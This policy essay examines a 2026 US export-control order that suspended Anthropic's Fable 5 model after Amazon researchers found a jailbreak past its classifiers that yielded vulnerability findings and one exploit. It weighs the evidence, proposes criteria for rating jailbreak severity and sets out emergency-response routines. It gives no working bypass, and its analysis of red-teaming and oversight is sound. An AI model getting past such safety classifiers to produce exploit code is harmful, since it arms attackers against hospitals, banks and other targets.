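In June 2026 American officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Within days they made a technical decision and gave the company about an hour and a half to carry it out. The bills before Congress, by contrast, would give a new regulator months to prepare.

### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary testing framework. He had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

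On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not produce anything dangerous.

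Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

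Over the next two weeks the company's engineers worked with officials and Amazon on a better safeguard. On 26 June Lutnick let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

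### What each side said it knew

Officials gave reasons that pointed to different dangers. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. But the order was a response to the Amazon report.

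A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" and that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. The same official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause without showing Anthropic what worried them.

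Anthropic's main reply was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could also reproduce the exploit code for one of them. Anthropic had a reason to make this claim because it wanted its product back, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it by giving the same task to another model.

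More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, also asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them regularly used rival models for security work, so they could compare. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. The officials would have been right to worry if the bypass had opened up all those abilities to Fable 5's users, so they needed to know whether it was narrow or universal.

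The government already had some evidence about Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, it had worked with American officials, AISI and private testers to attack them for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that CAISI later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its own account.

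Intelligence agencies had also tried Mythos on their own classified systems, where it found weaknesses within hours. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An official later told the Associated Press that finding a weakness within hours did not mean the model could exploit it that fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that the agencies were probing their own defences, and that nobody claims the model compromised a real system. The test was good evidence of what Mythos could do, but it could not show whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold.

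There is no published account of CAISI or the NSA trying the Amazon technique on other models before Lutnick sent his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of Congress had already asked for the order's factual basis and technical evaluation in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

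### Why the order was about nationality

Congress had given nobody the power to suspend a dangerous model, and the executive order disclaimed any licensing scheme. Export controls were available and fast. Kessler's bureau can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. It can do this without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

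The legal argument for using this power was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or code.

Officials could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the US as an export. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies only to listed countries,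 but his order covered every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June.

Export law classifies people by nationality, so the order did too. But the danger described in the Amazon report depended on what a user asked the model to do, and an American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign spy.

### How the order measures up

The order was poorly aimed at the cause of the harm. If officials feared the bypass, nationality was the wrong dividing line. Switching off Fable 5 for everyone stopped people using the bypass, but anyone who wanted the same help could get it from Kimi K2.7, which the American government could not withdraw. If officials instead wanted time to strengthen their own systems, the order makes more sense, because it kept a powerful model away from attackers for a few weeks. That reason still required evidence that Fable 5, with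 its safeguards, added much to the danger from models already on sale.

Whether the decision fitted the available evidence depends on the date. On the Friday evening, officials had a report of a bypass in a model whose sister version had alarmed the intelligence agencies, and they could not rule out that someone would extend the technique. But over the weekend they could have run the easiest useful test, which was to repeat the Amazon task on older models. Anthropic had told them the likely result on the first day. By the yardstick, officials are responsible for obvious tests that they skipped, and they have published no evidence that they ran this one.

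The order also demanded something Anthropic could not deliver, because no reliable method existed for checking the nationality of a mass-market product's users within 90 minutes. Transformer thinks officials knew this and wanted a complete shutdown. If so, they got one, but they should have ordered it openly so that people could debate whether it was justified. Demanding a model that nobody could ever jailbreak would have been equally unrealistic. Anthropic suspects that no developer can build one yet, and said that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

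The order was very disruptive. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the specialists warned that the order deprived defenders of a good tool. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A less disruptive measure was probably available. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to do that for all security work until testers had examined the bypass, while other customers kept using Fable 5.

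Revision was the order's strongest point. Officials eased it after two weeks and withdrew it four days later, but they had set no expiry date and had not told the public what would persuade them to lift it.

### Poor technique or a grudge

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. The Brennan Center notes that the order raised suspicions of a link to the dispute, but allies of the administration deny any link.

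The thought experiment from the first section asks us to consider whether officials would have chosen differently after excellent technical advice. If they wanted to punish Anthropic, the advice would not have mattered, because they would have found another reason to act. Some evidence counts against that motive. Two weeks later the government also restricted the release of GPT-5.6, whose developer had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Officials lifted the Fable 5 order once Anthropic had a fix.

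A third possible motive, which seems at least as likely as a grudge, is that officials wanted every developer to cooperate with the June framework. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, a commitment that had little to do with fixing one bypass. In July Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. If that was the motive, better technical advice would not have changed the decision.

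Even so, some of the mistakes were technical. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic or bargain with it had no reason to cut off part of its own signals intelligence agency. Doing so defeated one of the administration's aims, because three days after signing the June order, Trump had told the security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff.

### The case for the officials

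The officials had little time to decide. A needless shutdown would cost Anthropic a few weeks of business, which it could then resume, but a real hole in the safeguards could have let criminals attack hospitals or banks, and nobody could undo that harm. Officials could still switch the model off because Anthropic ran it on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. That would have been impossible if the weights had been downloadable.

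A break-even calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much of the shutdown this defence can justify. Suppose a shutdown costs 100 million a day and would prevent 20 billion of damage if the bypass is serious. A three-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a serious bypass is above 300 million ÷ 20 billion, or 1.5%. An official who first heard of the bypass that Friday could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. The remaining 16 days cost 1.6 billion, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 8%. But by then officials had Anthropic's comparison with other models and could have checked it, so their estimate should have fallen.

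The first weekend of the shutdown is much easier to defend than the two weeks that followed. Officials could say they were waiting for the improved classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests people make during ordinary coding, and the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

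The government handled its next case better. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The restriction came before the public launch, so it did not take away a tool that people already relied on, and it lasted only 13 days. But officials still had no published standard for deciding which customers could use the model or when to open it to everyone else.

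The framework was supposed to provide one. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it consists of cybersecurity tests and that a White House official said the agencies had met their August deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers sharing models with other governments. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

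Secrecy makes it harder to correct a badly designed test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard for which models the order covers. The director must consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. But the Brennan Center reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader.

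The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that the government would hold sensitive details about many models, which would make its systems a target for hackers.

The framework would probably not have prevented the Fable 5 crisis, even if it had existed in time. Its review takes place before release, and American officials and AISI did test Fable 5 before release. The bypass became known only afterwards, so the government also needs a procedure for faults that appear once people are using a model.

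### Weighing the repairs

The federally funded research centres that the federation proposes as testers would provide an outside check on the NSA's judgements. They would help in an emergency only if they already had the model, the tools and staff with security clearances, because there would be no time to arrange a contract on a Friday evening. The government could pay one team to be on call.

Publishing criteria would take fewer resources. The federation wants NIST to publish what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

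The hardest criterion to write is the one for a serious flaw. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily somebody could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first two points but might score higher on the others, since Anthropic described it as a simple request. If officials added up the four scores, a harmless, widely known trick could look like an emergency. The scale would work better if officials checked the first point before the others, so that a jailbreak offering nothing new never justified a shutdown. Companies are also writing a standard that could determine when the government may stop them, so CAISI should test the scale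 on past jailbreaks before anybody relies on it.

A statute would last longer than an executive measure, which the next president can cancel. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, CAISI would assess the model and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

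The proposal's requirement for written reasons is probably its most valuable part, because officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. The 30-day limit would have changed nothing in June, since officials withdrew the order after 18 days. A seven-day limit would be better, and renewal should require a comparison with other available models. The proposal also requires a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which seems too strict. An emergency power should let officials prevent an attack, so evidence of serious and imminent danger should be enough.

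The Atlantic Council acknowledges that if CAISI is given the job, companies may stop sharing bad news with it because their disclosures could lead to a shutdown. The Council therefore recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer. CAISI would also need a larger budget and a permanent director before it could produce a sound finding within a day. Congress could write these rules into any of the three pending bills.

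### Rehearsals and thresholds set in advance

Stock exchanges offer a good model of an emergency stop. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally halts for 15 minutes. Traders know the rule, it applies to all of them equally, and the halt ends automatically. A government can copy the short halt and the automatic end, even though nobody can measure the danger of a jailbreak as precisely as a share price.

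Governments also need a way to stop only the dangerous part of a service. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Anthropic had better information than most, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and the model had been on sale for only three days. It could probably have searched its records for anyone who had used the technique. Officials could then have known whether they were dealing with a laboratory finding or an attack in progress.

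A plan should also settle who is in charge. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argues that Australia's cyber response plan would involve the wrong people in many AI incidents. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon has not been hacked, so a cybersecurity minister may have little to contribute. The bureau that issued the Fable 5 order was not the body responsible for assessing models.

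Rehearsals are an easy way to discover such problems. In June 2024 CISA brought companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia together to practise responding to an AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise focused on how agencies, companies and foreign partners share information. CISA used the lessons in a playbook, which it published in January 2025 after a second exercise. The playbook can help a report like Amazon's reach the right people, but it covers voluntary cooperation and has no rule for when a commerce secretary should suspend a model.

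European officials have practised something closer to that choice. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, an imaginary frontier model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. The dilemma is realistic because a government may depend on the model it has to restrict, as the NSA did. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people playing the president's security advisers responded to an imaginary AI attack. It was run four times. The players discussed options that staff had already prepared. Real officials will have such options only if somebody writes them beforehand.

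An exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Officials had not carried out most of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

A government could rehearse a simple routine for the first day after somebody reports a bypass. Its testers would:

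1. reproduce the bypass on the current version of the model;
2. try the same task on older models and on ones that anyone can download;
3. have the developer search its records for earlier uses;
4. ask the intelligence agencies whether attackers are already using it.

If the bypass offers nothing new, the developer can fix it on its own schedule. If it helps with only a few tasks, the developer can block those tasks. Officials would suspend the whole model only if the bypass opened up a wide range of dangerous abilities that other models lack, or if an attack was already under way and no narrower measure would stop it.

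In October 2026 the NSA, CAISI, CISA and other agencies published ten practices for organisations whose AI agents take harmful actions during training or testing (NSA, 2026). They cover planning, containing an incident and reporting it. The government could use a similar document for its own decisions, with the names of the officials who can order a suspension and the evidence they must have first.
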